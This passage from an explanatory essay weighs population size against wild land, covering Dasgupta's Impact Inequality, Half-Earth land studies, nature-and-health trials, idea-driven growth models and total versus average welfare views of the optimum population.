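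Extinctions matter to human welfare only if people lose something by them. In the same interview, Wilson argues that ecosystems can collapse once enough species disappear, especially keystone species, on which many others depend. This danger is real, but it depends on which species disappear. Species with the smallest ranges usually die out first, and most of them play a minor part in their ecosystems. A region could lose many such species with little effect on its people, while the loss of one important predator could harm them badly. The number of species lost is therefore a weak guide to how much people lose, apart from uses they may later find for those species. The value of those uses depends on how long the future is. Governments could save most species by protecting less than half the planet if they chose the land well, but half may not be enough if they keep choosing as they do now.

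### The Impact Inequality

Economists call the ecosystems and resources that yield services to people natural capital. Partha Dasgupta argues that people are running it down and that a much smaller population could live better. The argument starts from what Dasgupta calls the Impact Inequality:

Ny/α > G(S)

- N is the world's population.
- y is output (GDP) per person, so Ny is world output.
- α is the output that people get from each unit of nature's goods and services, so Ny/α is how much of nature they use in a year. This is the ecological footprint, and it includes nature's work in absorbing waste.
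- S is the stock of natural capital.
- G(S) is how much that stock regenerates in a year.

The stock changes each year by G(S) minus Ny/α. Suppose a lake holds 1,000 tonnes of fish, which grow by 100 tonnes a year. If people catch 170 tonnes, or 1.7 times that growth, the stock falls by 70 tonnes and usually grows less the next year. In *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals* (Dasgupta, Dasgupta and Barrett 2021), the world's footprint is also 1.7 times what nature regenerates. The ratio was about 1 in the late 1960s.

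The same paper, and Dasgupta's later *How Many People Can Earth Support in Comfort?* (Dasgupta 2024), estimate the population at which the two sides would balance. The steps are:

1. Assume that world output is the square root of capital times workers. Capital here is a single total, K, of everything people have built plus natural capital.
2. Take 2019 as the starting point. Output was about 120 trillion dollars, at 2011 prices, and 3 billion of the 7.8 billion people alive were workers. The square root of K must then be about 2.2 billion.
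3. Assume that people use 1.5 times what nature can sustain, slightly less than the estimates, to be cautious. Divide K by 1.5, which lowers its square root to about 1.8 billion.
4. Choose 20,000 dollars a year per person as a comfortable income, and find the population whose output comes to exactly that much each.

The published estimate is 3.3 billion people, about the world's population in the early 1960s. The stated inputs give 3.1 billion, but they are so rough that the difference hardly matters. With a population of 9 billion, the sustainable income is about 11,800 dollars, the world average around the year 2000.

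The share of people who work cancels out of the calculation, and what remains is short:

sustainable population = present population × (present income ÷ chosen income)² ÷ 1.5

Present income is about 15,400 dollars, so this is 7.8 billion × 0.59 ÷ 1.5. The square is there because output rises only with the square root of the number of workers. Halving the population raises income by 41 per cent, so making people much richer takes a large fall in population.

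### Testing the 3.3 billion estimate

If people took only what nature regenerates, the factor of 1.5 would drop out, and the formula would still allow only 4.6 billion people at 20,000 dollars each. Because the model holds capital fixed, average income can rise only if the population shrinks. Dasgupta holds capital fixed because building more machines and roads would draw down nature further. But the result then depends as much on that choice as on how much people overuse the planet.

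The figure of 1.5 is also doubtful, because clean power would remove much of the excess. But the footprint is a poor measure of damage such as soil erosion and extinction, so a world with a balanced footprint could still be losing natural capital.

Dasgupta and colleagues report that, across 136 countries, doubling income per head raises the footprint per head by only about a third. At that rate, two people on 10,000 dollars each have about one and a half times the footprint of one person on 20,000. This counts against a very large population of modest means. It also means that, at the same average income, an unequal world would use less of nature than an equal one and could hold more people, although Dasgupta and colleagues state that it would hold fewer.

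Technology changes the estimate most. In the formula, the sustainable population grows with the square of productivity. If the same capital and workers produced twice as much while taking no more from nature, the sustainable population would quadruple to about 12 billion, above the UN's projected peak. At 1 per cent growth a year, productivity would double in 70 years.

The extra output might not leave nature alone. By the paper's estimates, between 1992 and 2014 α rose by 3.5 per cent a year and output by 3.4 per cent, while nature's power to regenerate fell by 1.2 per cent, so use kept rising relative to regeneration. Closing the gap in the ten years to 2030 would have needed α to rise by 10 per cent a year. If nature had held steady, the old rate of 3.5 per cent would have closed it in about 15 years with no growth in output, but in more than 500 years with output growing as before.

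Dasgupta has a strong reply to those who expect technology to solve the problem unaided. Most of nature is free to use, and governments subsidize its exploitation by some $4 trillion to $6 trillion a year, so in effect its price is negative. Inventors therefore look for ways to save labour and machines and have little reason to save nature. If people paid what nature's services are worth, inventors would work on saving nature instead, and Dasgupta thinks our descendants might then live better than people do on average now. In making this argument, Dasgupta also concedes that the limit depends on prices and laws as well as on the planet. Dasgupta would treat the 3.3 billion figure more as a sign of how fast people have overstrained nature than as a prescription, and the 2021 paper stresses that its estimates are crude.

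### Can made things replace natural ones?

Whether a dense, engineered world can sustain human welfare depends on how far produced capital can replace natural capital. If output is the square root of the product of machines and nature, 100 units of each give 100 units of output, and if nature halves, doubling the machines restores output. If output instead equals the smaller of the two, halving nature halves output, and adding machines doesn't help. Dasgupta and colleagues' view is closer to the second case. They treat produced and natural capital as complements because everything people make eventually returns to the Earth as waste, which ecosystems must absorb.

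Between 1992 and 2014, produced capital per person doubled and natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 per cent, while people grew richer. This could mean that machines replaced what nature had provided, or that people grew richer by using up natural capital they would need later.

People depend on wild land more for some services than for others. Sea walls, filtration plants and reservoirs can protect coasts, clean water and hold back floods, though somebody must pay to build and maintain them for as long as people live there. Wheat and rice do not need bees. In a review of Wilson's book in *Conservation* (Pimm 2016), the ecologist Stuart Pimm describes a supermarket in Key Largo, Florida, 500 metres from the Atlantic, where the fish counter is covered with farmed salmon and tilapia and scallops from the Southern Hemisphere. Pimm presents this as a loss, but the customers still have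 fish, partly because farms have replaced a wild fishery and partly because boats have moved on to other people's seas. Of these two solutions, only farming could work for the whole planet.

Services that act on the whole planet would be the hardest to replace. Forests and soils hold carbon that would otherwise warm the climate, and forests recycle the rain that falls on farmland downwind. Existing substitutes, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, need a great deal of energy, and the dense engineered world would already be using vast amounts. That world could manage with much less nature than people use today, but its safety would depend on its equipment never failing for long.

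### How much land the services need

Neither the Impact Inequality nor the 3.3 billion calculation has a term for land. Dasgupta and colleagues mention Half-Earth only as an example of the kind of limit they mean. Studies that map where the services come from are more informative about area.

*Mapping the planet's critical areas for biodiversity and nature's contributions to people* (Neugarten, Chaplin-Kramer and colleagues, 2024) covers ten services, including flood control, pollination, timber, grazing, carbon storage and having nature within an hour's travel. A computer search found that keeping 90 per cent of the services' current level would take at least 36 per cent of the world's land outside Antarctica. Adding minimum targets for 26,709 species of land vertebrates raised this to 44 per cent, and keeping all existing reserves as well raised it to 49 per cent. The best choice of 30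 per cent of the land would keep 65 per cent of the services' current level, or 45 per cent if it had to include the existing reserves.

So one figure close to one half is based on human needs, but it covers a different kind of land from Wilson's half. The study measured many of the services by how many people they reach, so much of the priority land is near or upstream of towns. Deserts and the far north, where reserves are cheapest to create, score low. More than a third of the priority land is also well suited to farming, energy, mining or building. Neugarten and colleagues did not intend it for strict reserves, since some of the services require that people can cut timber and graze animals there.

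*Mapping the planet's critical natural assets* (Chaplin-Kramer, Neugarten and colleagues 2022), an earlier map by many of the same researchers, found that twelve local services needed 30 per cent of all land, rising to 44 per cent with carbon storage and the recycling of rain. About 87 per cent of people benefited from this land, though only 16 per cent lived on it. Both maps describe today's population where it lives now. If most people moved into a few hundred very large cities, the land that protects them from floods and cleans their water would shrink to the areas around and upstream of those cities, while carbon storage would matter as much as before.

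*Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (Rockström, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes that largely intact ecosystems should cover 50 to 60 per cent of the land, compared with 45 to 50 per cent today, to keep carbon, water and nutrients cycling and to halt extinctions. People could still live on this land and use it sustainably. The lower figure is a minimum, set at roughly what remains today. The right figure depends partly on how much carbon people still need forests to absorb, so a world that had stopped burning fossil fuels would need less intact land.

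They also set a standard for land that people have already changed. At least 20 to 25 per cent of every square kilometre should be semi-natural habitat, and up to half on steep or easily eroded slopes. The habitat has to be nearby because many insects that pollinate crops or eat pests travel only a few hundred metres, and only plants on the same slope can hold its soil. About two-thirds of the land that people dominate falls short of this standard. A later assessment, *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems*, sets the minimum for farmland lower, at 10 to 25 per cent.

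If half the planet stayed wild and a fifth to a quarter of the other half were hedges, copses and rough grass, about 60 per cent of the land would be left to nature in some form. In Mongabay's *Will protecting half the Earth save biodiversity?* (2018), the conservationist Kümpel likewise expects that counting ecosystem services would mean conserving substantially more than half. That would make it harder to grow food with land sparing, because distant wild reserves do not pollinate orchards. But in the models in *Projected landscape-scale repercussions of global action for climate and biodiversity protection*, farmland could include 20 per cent semi-natural habitat without lower farm productivity, mainly by moving cropland. Indoor farms would need no such habitat, so the case for keeping nature near farms weakens as food production moves indoors.

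### Mill on solitude

People also value the experience of nature, which a sea wall cannot replace. The classic statement of this is in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), by the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill. Economists of the time dreaded the "stationary state", in which wealth and population stop growing, but Mill thought it would on the whole be a considerable improvement. Once no one was poor, people could spend their energies on living well, and moral and cultural progress could continue.

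Mill accepted that there was room for many more people, but thought that the most populous countries were already dense enough to provide all the benefits of cooperation and company. He thought further growth would do them some harm even if everyone had enough food and clothing. He argued that being alone often is essential to depth of thought and character, and that solitude amid natural beauty produces ideas that both individuals and society need. He also found little satisfaction in a world "with nothing left to the spontaneous activity of nature", where farmers had ploughed every pasture and pulled out every hedgerow to feed a larger but no happier population.

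Mill's complaints are separate. People can be alone in a room with a door, which a well-built tower can provide. The ploughed-up world he describes comes from expansion with poor yields, and a dense world that grew its food on little land could avoid it. The hedgerows and wild flowers are small and close to home. Only solitude amid grandeur needs large wild places, and Mill did not estimate how many people want it or how often.

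Wilson's version of the argument is biophilia, the idea that people have inherited an affinity for other living things. Wilson told Mark that this affinity is a readiness to learn one thing rather than another, which experience must develop. As evidence, he described experiments in which people around the world preferred to live on a rise beside water, with a cliff or forest behind them and a view over grassland dotted with trees. Human ancestors would have been safer and better fed in such a place. Lynn's *Setting aside half the Earth for 'rewilding'* quotes a 1993 book in which Wilson based an ethic of conservation on "the hereditary needs of our own species". However, the preferred landscape is close to what designers of city parks have long tried to build, and it looks little like rainforest or tundra. If biophilia is real, it supports the case for green surroundings more clearly than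 for wilderness.

### What studies of nature and health have found

Two theories explain why nature might do people good. According to attention restoration theory, concentrating tires the mind, and the mind recovers in places that hold people's interest without effort and feel far from daily routine. According to stress reduction theory, natural surroundings calm the body directly. Both theories predict a benefit from parks and gardens as well as from wilderness.

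The trials mostly show a benefit. The 2026 meta-analysis *Effects of green exercise on mental health in older adults* pooled studies comparing exercise in natural surroundings with other conditions. It reported differences in standard deviations, which measure how much scores typically vary from person to person. On average, people who exercised in natural surroundings scored 0.48 standard deviations better than people on a waiting list (95 per cent interval 0.14 to 0.81), 0.70 better than those who exercised in urban settings, and 0.79 better than those who exercised indoors.

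Taken together, these numbers are hard to believe. If green exercise is 0.48 better than doing nothing and 0.79 better than indoor exercise, then indoor exercise should leave older people worse off than doing nothing, which contradicts much other evidence that exercise helps. The three comparisons draw on different studies, and the studies that used a waiting list disagreed strongly with one another. People also know whether they are in a park or a gym, and may report the mood they expect to have. A modest benefit is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The analysis found no significant difference between types of green space, but some of the groups it compared had as few as three studies.

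A wider review, *The effectiveness of nature‐based interventions on mental health*, also from 2026, reports effects from negligible to large. Walks in nature and gardening therapy were the most tested treatments. Natural outdoor settings generally did better than urban or indoor ones, but the studies differed too much in design for the reviewers to work out why. Huemer, Hu and Aiona-Agra (2026), in *Does attention matter more than exposure?*, randomly assigned 35 people to a guided 15-minute mindfulness session in nature or an ordinary outdoor walk each day for two weeks. The guided group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Because both groups went outdoors, the trial tested the effect of guidance rather than the effect of being in nature.

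Most of this research concerns places near home. *Effects of urban green exercise on mental health* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 randomised trials with 980 adults, all in urban green space. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Nature Exposure Dose* (Bettmann, Speelman and colleagues, 2025) includes any stay of at least ten minutes in a real natural setting. Another review, *Comparative efficacy of green exercise versus indoor exercise for depression and anxiety*, puts parks, forests, beaches and trails into one category, so its results cannot be used to tell whether a remote forest does more for people than a park.

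The few comparisons of wild and tended nature rely mainly on how people respond to scenes. In *Wilderness Is the Prototype of Nature*, a 2023 study, participants judged wilderness more restorative than urban nature whether or not they felt close to nature, but those who felt little connection to nature preferred "domesticated" nature to wild nature. In the experiment in *Does Digital Nature Enhance Social Aspirations?*, a dense wild forest restored people most, although among tended scenes they liked a medium density best. *The Wilderness Solo Experience* examines solitude, largely through interviews, including one set with twenty volunteers who reported a shift away from analytical thinking. Their accounts agree well with Mill's view of solitude. But people who volunteer for time in the wild are those most likely to enjoy it, and none of these studies followed a population that had lost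 its wilderness.

### Parks near home and remote wilderness

A dense world could supply most of the benefits that the trials have measured. If every resident had 50 square metres of park in addition to the 25 square metres of ground per person in Hong Kong, a city would still hold about 13,000 people per square kilometre. For 100 billion people, the parks would cover some 5 million square kilometres, or 3 per cent of the planet's land, which is much less than food and energy would need. Crowded cities often lack parks because builders outbid everyone else for land in the centre, so planners would have to reserve the space before the towers went up.

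Solitude in wild country is different, because it depends on wild land per person. Suppose half the planet's land were wild and everyone spent one week a year there. With 10 billion people, about 190 million would be there at any moment, or between two and three per square kilometre. With 100 billion, there would be about 25 per square kilometre, roughly Sweden's population density, and each visitor would be about 200 metres from the next. Guides and permits could spread visitors out, but only by making visits shorter or rarer. A much larger population would therefore leave each person with less solitude, even if as much land stayed wild.

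Some people want wild places to exist even though they will never go there, as a man in Jakarta might hope that tigers survive. If such wishes count towards welfare, the same tiger forest can satisfy ten billion people as easily as one billion, and it needs to be only as large as the tigers require. These wishes are a strong reason to keep some wild land of every kind, but they support keeping half the planet wild only if many people want that much.

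## What additional people do for one another's welfare

A larger population leaves each person less solitude, but people also benefit from one another. Many economists now believe that one of these benefits, the supply of new ideas, keeps growing with population, whereas Mill thought further growth would add nothing to them. When somebody works out how to prevent a disease, everyone else can use the discovery. If that benefit is large, more people would raise the welfare of those already alive, apart from any value in the added lives themselves, and a small population would suffer a loss that wild land could not make up for.

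### Songs, hammers and vaccines

In *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes information goods from material goods. A hammer is a material good. Somebody has to make each one, and it serves one user at a time. A song is an information good, because its value lies in a pattern that people can copy. Recording it takes a lot of work, but a billion people can then listen with very little extra work. Ord also counts software, scientific discoveries and new systems of government as information goods.

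Suppose a song costs $100,000 to record and is worth a dollar to one person in a thousand. It is worth $8 million in a world of 8 billion people and $16 million in a world of 16 billion, but it still costs $100,000 to record. If a hammer costs $10 to make and is worth $15 to its owner, each owner gains $5 in either world, and supplying twice as many owners takes twice as much steel.

Each dose of a vaccine is a material good, but the design is information. Suppose a disease strikes one person in 100,000 each year, and a vaccine against it would cost $4 billion to develop and stay useful for 20 years. Suppose also that preventing a case is worth $2,000 after subtracting the cost of the doses. Among 8 billion people, the vaccine would prevent 1.6 million cases, worth $3.2 billion, so it would not repay its development cost. Among 16 billion people, the benefit would be $6.4 billion, so the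 vaccine would be worth developing and everyone would get its protection. Ord makes the same point about unusual tastes in music and books, which attract more artists and publishers when more people share them.

Some public projects also cost the same however many people pay for them. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, gives carbon capture and climate-resilient infrastructure as examples with high fixed costs. Removing a trillion tonnes of past carbon dioxide at $100 a tonne would cost $20,000 each for 5 billion people and $10,000 each for 10 billion, though the larger population would probably have emitted more in the meantime.

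Additional people also produce information goods. They would write more bad songs as well as more good ones, but listeners can ignore the bad ones. Ord accepts that twice as many people might not create twice as much value, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first and nobody has time to watch every good film. In that case, information workers in a doubled population could each work 20 hours a week instead of 40, have more leisure and together produce as much as before. This works only if the larger population can also get its food, energy and housing at the same cost per person.

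### Ideas in models of growth

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a simple model of history on this reasoning. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use every invention, so

growth rate of technology = g × p

where p is the population and g is how much each person adds on average. If a billion people improve technology by 0.25 per cent a year, two billion improve it by 0.5 per cent. For most of history the food supply limited the population, so better technology led to more people, who then improved technology faster. Population should therefore have grown faster the larger it was. Kremer's figures fit this. Growth was below 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, about 0.04 per cent from then until the year 1, 0.07 per cent from then until 1600, and 2 per cent in the 1960s, after which it slowed.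 The ancient figures are rough, but errors in them could hardly account for so large a change.

Population and technology rose together, so this record cannot show how much each drove the other. Kremer has better evidence from regions that lost contact with one another when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
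| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

The larger a region was, the more people it had room for at the start and the more advanced its technology was by 1500. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the art of making bone tools, and the people of tiny Flinders Island nearby had died out. If population made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order only one time in 24. But four cases are few, and the regions differed in other ways. Eurasia, for example, had many more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

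Kremer says he does not intend the model as an argument for more people, since it leaves out exhaustible resources and crowding may make people poorer and so less inventive. But he estimates that this second effect would have to be very strong to matter. In a poor farming economy where a third of all income goes to land, added people would slow technological progress only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

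A more serious objection is that ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip took some 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, allows for this with a second equation:

growth rate of knowledge = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

N is the population, A is the stock of knowledge, and α is a constant. A λ below 1 means that some researchers duplicate one another's work. The larger β is, the harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. Jones uses estimates that put β at about 3 when λ is 1. Each doubling of knowledge then cuts its growth rate to an eighth, unless the population also grows eightfold. If knowledge now grows by 1 per cent a year and the population stays constant, knowledge will take about 230 years to double, instead of the 70 it would take at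 a steady 1 per cent. The next doubling will take almost 1,900 years. Each additional person therefore adds less than in Kremer's model, but growth slows without additional people.

### What happens if the population keeps shrinking

Jones's main result concerns a population that falls for ever. Suppose it falls by 1 per cent a year. This year's population supplies one unit of research, next year's supplies 0.99, the year after that 0.98, and so on. The whole infinite series adds up to only 100 units, so all future generations together will do as much research as today's population could do in a century. Knowledge then approaches a ceiling:

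final income ÷ present income = (1 + β × g ÷ (λ × η))^(1/β)

Here g is the present growth rate of income and η is the rate at which the population falls. With both at 1 per cent, λ at 1 and β at 3, income would level off at the cube root of 4, or about 1.6, times its present level. Other plausible values of λ and β give 1.9. Living standards would end up 60 to 90 per cent above today's and stay there while the population shrank towards zero. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, income would level off at 2.7 times its present level.

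This result matters less to the choice between Half-Earth and a dense engineered world than it may seem, because it depends on endless population decline. In the same model, living standards under a constant population keep rising without limit, though more and more slowly. A steady population of 10 billion, or even 3 billion, would avoid the Empty Planet, and Half-Earth does not require the population to keep falling after it reaches a chosen size.

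### *After the Spike*

Spears and Geruso, in *After the Spike* (2025), turn this research into an argument for general readers. Morris, in a review also called *After the Spike*, quotes the book's three "big claims": the most likely future is one in which people have too few children to replace themselves and the population falls exponentially; a stable population would be better overall than a shrinking one; and nobody yet knows how to achieve stability. According to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Key Takeaways from "After the Spike"* (2025), Geruso said at a launch event that if the whole world had the American birth rate of about 1.6 children for every two adults, the population would fall by two-thirds every century. Geruso expects this to slow progress, because people make the discoveries that improve everyone's lives.

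*Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effects of a stable population rather than a shrinking one. It compares the decline demographers expect with a scenario in which every low-fertility country returns to replacement level immediately and the world population settles at about 13.5 billion. Even with slow progress on cutting emissions, the stable scenario is only 0.08 °C warmer by 2200, because each person emits far less by the time the two populations differ much. Productivity is about 3 per cent higher in 2100 and over 10 per cent higher in 2200. But output per person is lower for some decades, because the extra children need support before they can work.

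These gains are fairly small. By 2200 the stable world has 90 per cent more people, and a productivity gain of 10 per cent equals about five years of growth at 2 per cent a year. The gap would widen later if the other population kept shrinking. But over the next two centuries, the benefit to other people is a weak reason to prefer the larger population, and the argument for it depends more on the value of the added lives.

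Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, doubts the forecast because nobody has a good record of predicting social behaviour a century ahead. People living among empty houses might well choose larger families, and having few children now doesn't stop later generations from having more. Jones's model only partly supports this. In a version where parents choose how many children to have, a long enough decline can become permanent even under the best policy, because each extra researcher adds less to a large stock of knowledge. In his calibration, though, that happens only after productivity growth has dropped to 0.1 per cent a year, which leaves plenty of time to reverse the decline.

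Karpf also objects that the arguments for a stable population would equally support a massive increase. This is true of the argument from ideas. In the growth models, a larger population always finds more ideas, so the argument gives no reason for the population to stop growing at 13.5 billion instead of 100 billion. Any reason to stop has to come from the drawbacks of a larger population.

The Overpopulation Project's *A shrinking population might actually be a good thing* replies that productivity drives growth, whatever the number of workers. In 1870 half of Americans farmed to feed 38 million people, and now fewer than 2 per cent feed 340 million. But much of that productivity came from tractors, fertiliser and better seed, whose inventors worked in many countries and sold to a large market, so the example supports the case for more people at least as well as the case against it.

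### Ideas against thinner resources

Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, weigh the benefit of more ideas against the loss from sharing natural resources among more people. They estimate that a population that is 1 per cent larger in the long run will eventually have about 0.3 per cent higher productivity through ideas (0.2 to 0.5 per cent in the studies they rely on most), but will lose about 0.03 per cent because each person has fewer natural resources. On those figures, a population twice as large would end up about 20 per cent richer per person, and one half as large about 17 per cent poorer.

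Dasgupta calculates that a smaller population would be richer, but he holds all capital fixed and leaves out the effect of ideas. Eden and Kuruc hold only nature fixed and assume that people build machines and buildings in proportion to their numbers. This is more realistic unless the building uses up nature, so the disagreement is largely about how much nature contributes to production.

Eden and Kuruc measure the contribution of natural resources to the economy by the share of the world's income that goes to the owners of farmland, timber and minerals. This share is about 3 per cent and has not risen in fifty years, even though the population doubled. But owners are not paid for the carbon that forests store or the rain that forests recycle, so the share misses most of the services that wild land provides. Eden and Kuruc consider these services separately and assume that a larger population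 would not damage them, which is the point in dispute in a comparison with Half-Earth.

They calculate that if 1 per cent more people also destroyed 1 per cent of the natural resources available, the cost would double to 0.06 per cent, still far below the benefit. The extra people would have to destroy nearly 10 per cent to cancel the benefit. However, if nature's true contribution were 15 per cent, counting the services that nobody pays for, destroying 1 per cent would be enough. The 15 per cent is hypothetical, but nobody has a reliable measure of the real figure.

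The estimate is also most reliable for populations close to today's. If it held for a population of 100 billion, people would be about twice as rich as they are now, but Eden and Kuruc say they have little confidence in results for much larger populations.

### Crowded cities

Higher density might help people produce ideas even if the population stayed the same. Kremer cites the economist Simon Kuznets, who noticed that innovation concentrates in cities and attributed this to closer contact and greater specialisation. *Population, Population Density, and Technological Change* adds density to Kremer's model and reports that this explains the historical patterns better than the original model does.

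Eden and Kuruc cite studies finding that incomes rose in places that gained people. One looked at West Germany, which took in some 8 million ethnic Germans expelled from eastern Europe after the Second World War. Because these movements did not change world population, the studies are evidence for the benefits of larger local markets and closer contact, but only indirect evidence that a larger world would be richer.

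Most estimates for cities in rich countries put the rise in productivity when a city doubles in size at about 2 to 5 per cent, but rents rise too. A worker who earns $50,000 and spends 30 per cent of it on housing gains $1,500 from a 3 per cent pay rise, and loses it all if rents rise by 10 per cent. The extra rent goes to landowners, so it is not lost to the city as a whole, but smaller homes, traffic, noise and the faster spread of infections are real losses that grow with the city.

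In surveys of life satisfaction, people in the cities of poor countries usually rate their lives higher than villagers do, probably because they have better jobs, schools and clinics. In several rich countries, though, people in the largest cities are slightly less satisfied than people in small towns and the countryside, despite higher pay. These comparisons are weak evidence that where people live causes the difference, because people choose where to live. The Dutch are happy on average, which shows that a densely settled country can be a good place to live, but the Netherlands has many medium-sized towns and no city close to the size of Tokyo.

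A reader who hates cities raised a related objection to Pueyo's plan for 100 billion people. If 20 per cent of them wanted to live at about 400 people per square kilometre, they would need 50 million square kilometres, a third of the planet's land. Pueyo replied that most people like the surroundings they grew up in, so as more children grow up in cities, only 5 to 10 billion people would want to live in the country. At that density, even they would take up 8 to 17 per cent of all land, far more than the cities. People who dislike density may therefore leave less room for wild land than city dwellers do. Half-Earth with today's population also depends on dense towns, but far fewer people would want to live outside them.

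### Numbers, connection and education

Kremer's evidence from isolated regions is as much about contact between people as about population size. Tasmania fell behind because its few thousand people could not learn from anyone else. Belgium, as Kremer notes, had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was much richer, because it had the schooling and institutions to use inventions from everywhere. Ord likewise says that the value of an information good depends on how many people have access to it as well as how many would benefit.

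Rich countries have grown more through education and research than through rising population. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* cites a calculation by Jones that temporary changes, mainly longer schooling and a rising share of workers in research, account for about 1.7 percentage points of the 2 per cent annual growth in American incomes since the 1950s. Population growth accounts for most of the rest. The share of people doing research cannot rise for ever, and when such temporary changes run out, growth in Jones's models depends on population again.

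The world is far from running out of potential researchers. Roughly one person in 700 works as a researcher, against about one in 125 in South Korea. If the whole world reached South Korea's share, there would be nearly six times as many researchers with no increase in population. Jones describes a related possibility, "finding new Einsteins", which means bringing in the talented people whom poverty in China and India, and barriers against women, have kept out of research. Some of the added researchers would be less gifted than current ones, but many able people have never had the chance to do research.

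Machines may also supply ideas. Jones names artificial intelligence as one way living standards could keep rising while the population falls, and AI systems already do part of the work of research. Asked about AI at the launch event, Geruso said that its effects would come within years or a decade, while the population was still growing. That is a good reason not to expect a shrinking population to solve problems caused by AI, but it doesn't answer the objection that people may no longer be the main source of ideas by the time the population shrinks. If machines take over most research, additional people will still enlarge the audience for each idea and share its cost, but they will matter much less as inventors.

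A larger world population therefore helps produce more ideas, but it is only one of several ways to do so, and the only one that competes with wild land. By Eden and Kuruc's figures, going from 10 to 20 billion people would eventually raise incomes by about a fifth, but feeding them, even on a vegetarian diet, would take twice as much cropland at present yields. Giving the whole world South Korea's share of researchers would raise incomes by about 70 per cent at the same rate of return, and would need almost no land.

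## Total welfare, average welfare and the best number of people

Additional people contribute ideas and larger markets to everyone else, but they also have lives of their own. The comparison with Half-Earth depends heavily on how much those added lives count, because more lives are the main advantage of a dense engineered world. The two simplest answers are the total view and the average view. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of everyone's welfare, so adding a life above the zero level improves the world if it makes no one else worse off. On the average view, an outcome is better the higher the welfare per person, so adding a life improves the world only if it raises the average.

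### Sidgwick's distinction

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick distinguished total from average happiness in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. Utilitarians held that people should promote the greatest happiness, but they had mostly overlooked what this implies when the number of people can change. Sidgwick assumed that most lives contain more pleasure than pain, so he considered a larger population better if average happiness stays the same. If growth lowers the average, the additional people's happiness has to be weighed against the happiness that the others lose. Sidgwick concluded that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. Economists of the school of Malthus had often assumed that it should stop growing when the average is highest.

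Ord illustrates the difference with a choice between 5 billion very happy people and 10 billion people who are almost as happy. Suppose average welfare is 8 in the first group and 7 in the second. The average view favours the first group. The total view favours the second, because its welfare adds up to 70 billion rather than 40 billion, and would do so as long as its average welfare stayed above 4. When both outcomes contain the same number of people, the two views rank them the same way.

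The philosopher Hilary Greaves writes in *Optimum population size* that nearly all early economic work on the optimum population, meaning the feasible number of people that makes the outcome best, aimed for the highest average welfare. James Meade in 1955 and Partha Dasgupta in 1969 developed models for the total view. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, still regards Sidgwick's step as one of three errors that sent utilitarian thought off course. But Sidgwick complained that earlier utilitarians had overlooked the question, and the history of the idea does not settle which answer is right.

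Thinking of real people makes the case for counting added lives easier to feel. Ord asks readers to imagine that Britain and Ireland had always been empty, while the rest of the world went on as before. Fewer than a billion people have ever lived there, but Ord thinks their absence would have been a great loss, even if they had never done anything for anyone else. Yet campaigners often speak of lowering the world's population by a billion without mentioning any such loss.

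### How welfare per person changes with numbers

In Greaves's model, w(N) is the welfare per person when N people are alive. It is low when N is small, because a tiny society has nobody to spare for printing, advanced medicine or teaching. As N grows, w(N) rises because people can specialise, reaches a peak, and then falls because of crowding, pollution and shortages. The model covers a single point in time and ignores how today's population affects later generations.

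An invented curve shows how the two views use this information. Let N be in billions, and let

w(N) = 9 − √N − 4/N

The 9 is the welfare each person would approach as their consumption grew without limit. The √N is the welfare each person loses because N people share the planet's resources. The 4/N is each person's share of burdens that don't grow with population, such as developing a vaccine.

| Population (billions) | Welfare per person | Total welfare (billions) |
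|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 24 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 50 |
| 16 | 4.8 | 76 |
| 25 | 3.8 | 96 |
| 36 | 2.9 | 104 |
| 49 | 1.9 | 94 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 60 |

Under the average view, the best population is 4 billion, where welfare per person peaks. Total welfare is still rising at that point, because another person would have a good life without lowering the welfare of the others. Under the total view, the best population is 36 billion. Beyond that, an additional person lowers the others' combined welfare by more than he or she gains.

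The exact condition follows from adding one person. The newcomer's own life adds w(N) to the total. The newcomer also lowers the welfare of each of the N others by a small amount, −w′(N), where w′ is the slope of the curve. The total stops rising when the gain equals the loss:

w(N) = −N × w′(N)

In the example, at 36 billion people, adding another billion lowers everyone's welfare by about 0.08. The existing people together lose about 2.9 billion units (36 billion times 0.08), which equals the welfare of the added billion at 2.9 each. The total is greatest at this point, where 1 per cent more people would lower welfare per person by 1 per cent. For any curve of this general shape, the total view's best population is larger than the average view's but still finite.

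Nobody has measured how welfare actually varies with population, and Ord thinks it very unclear whether the world has passed either the population that maximizes average welfare or the one that maximizes total welfare. The two can be far apart. On the invented curve, every population between 4 and 36 billion is too large on the average view and too small on the total view, so two people could agree on all the facts about a world of 9 billion and still disagree about whether it should grow.

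### How well off people are at the total view's best population

To find out how good lives would be at the total view's optimum, Greaves starts with an unrealistic case in which the total amount available to consume is fixed, whatever the population. On the average view the best population is then one person, who gets everything. On the total view, another person is worth adding if the welfare of the new life exceeds what the others lose by giving up that person's share. If c is consumption per person, this loss is c multiplied by w′(c), the welfare that a little more consumption brings. At the optimum

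w(c) = c × w′(c)

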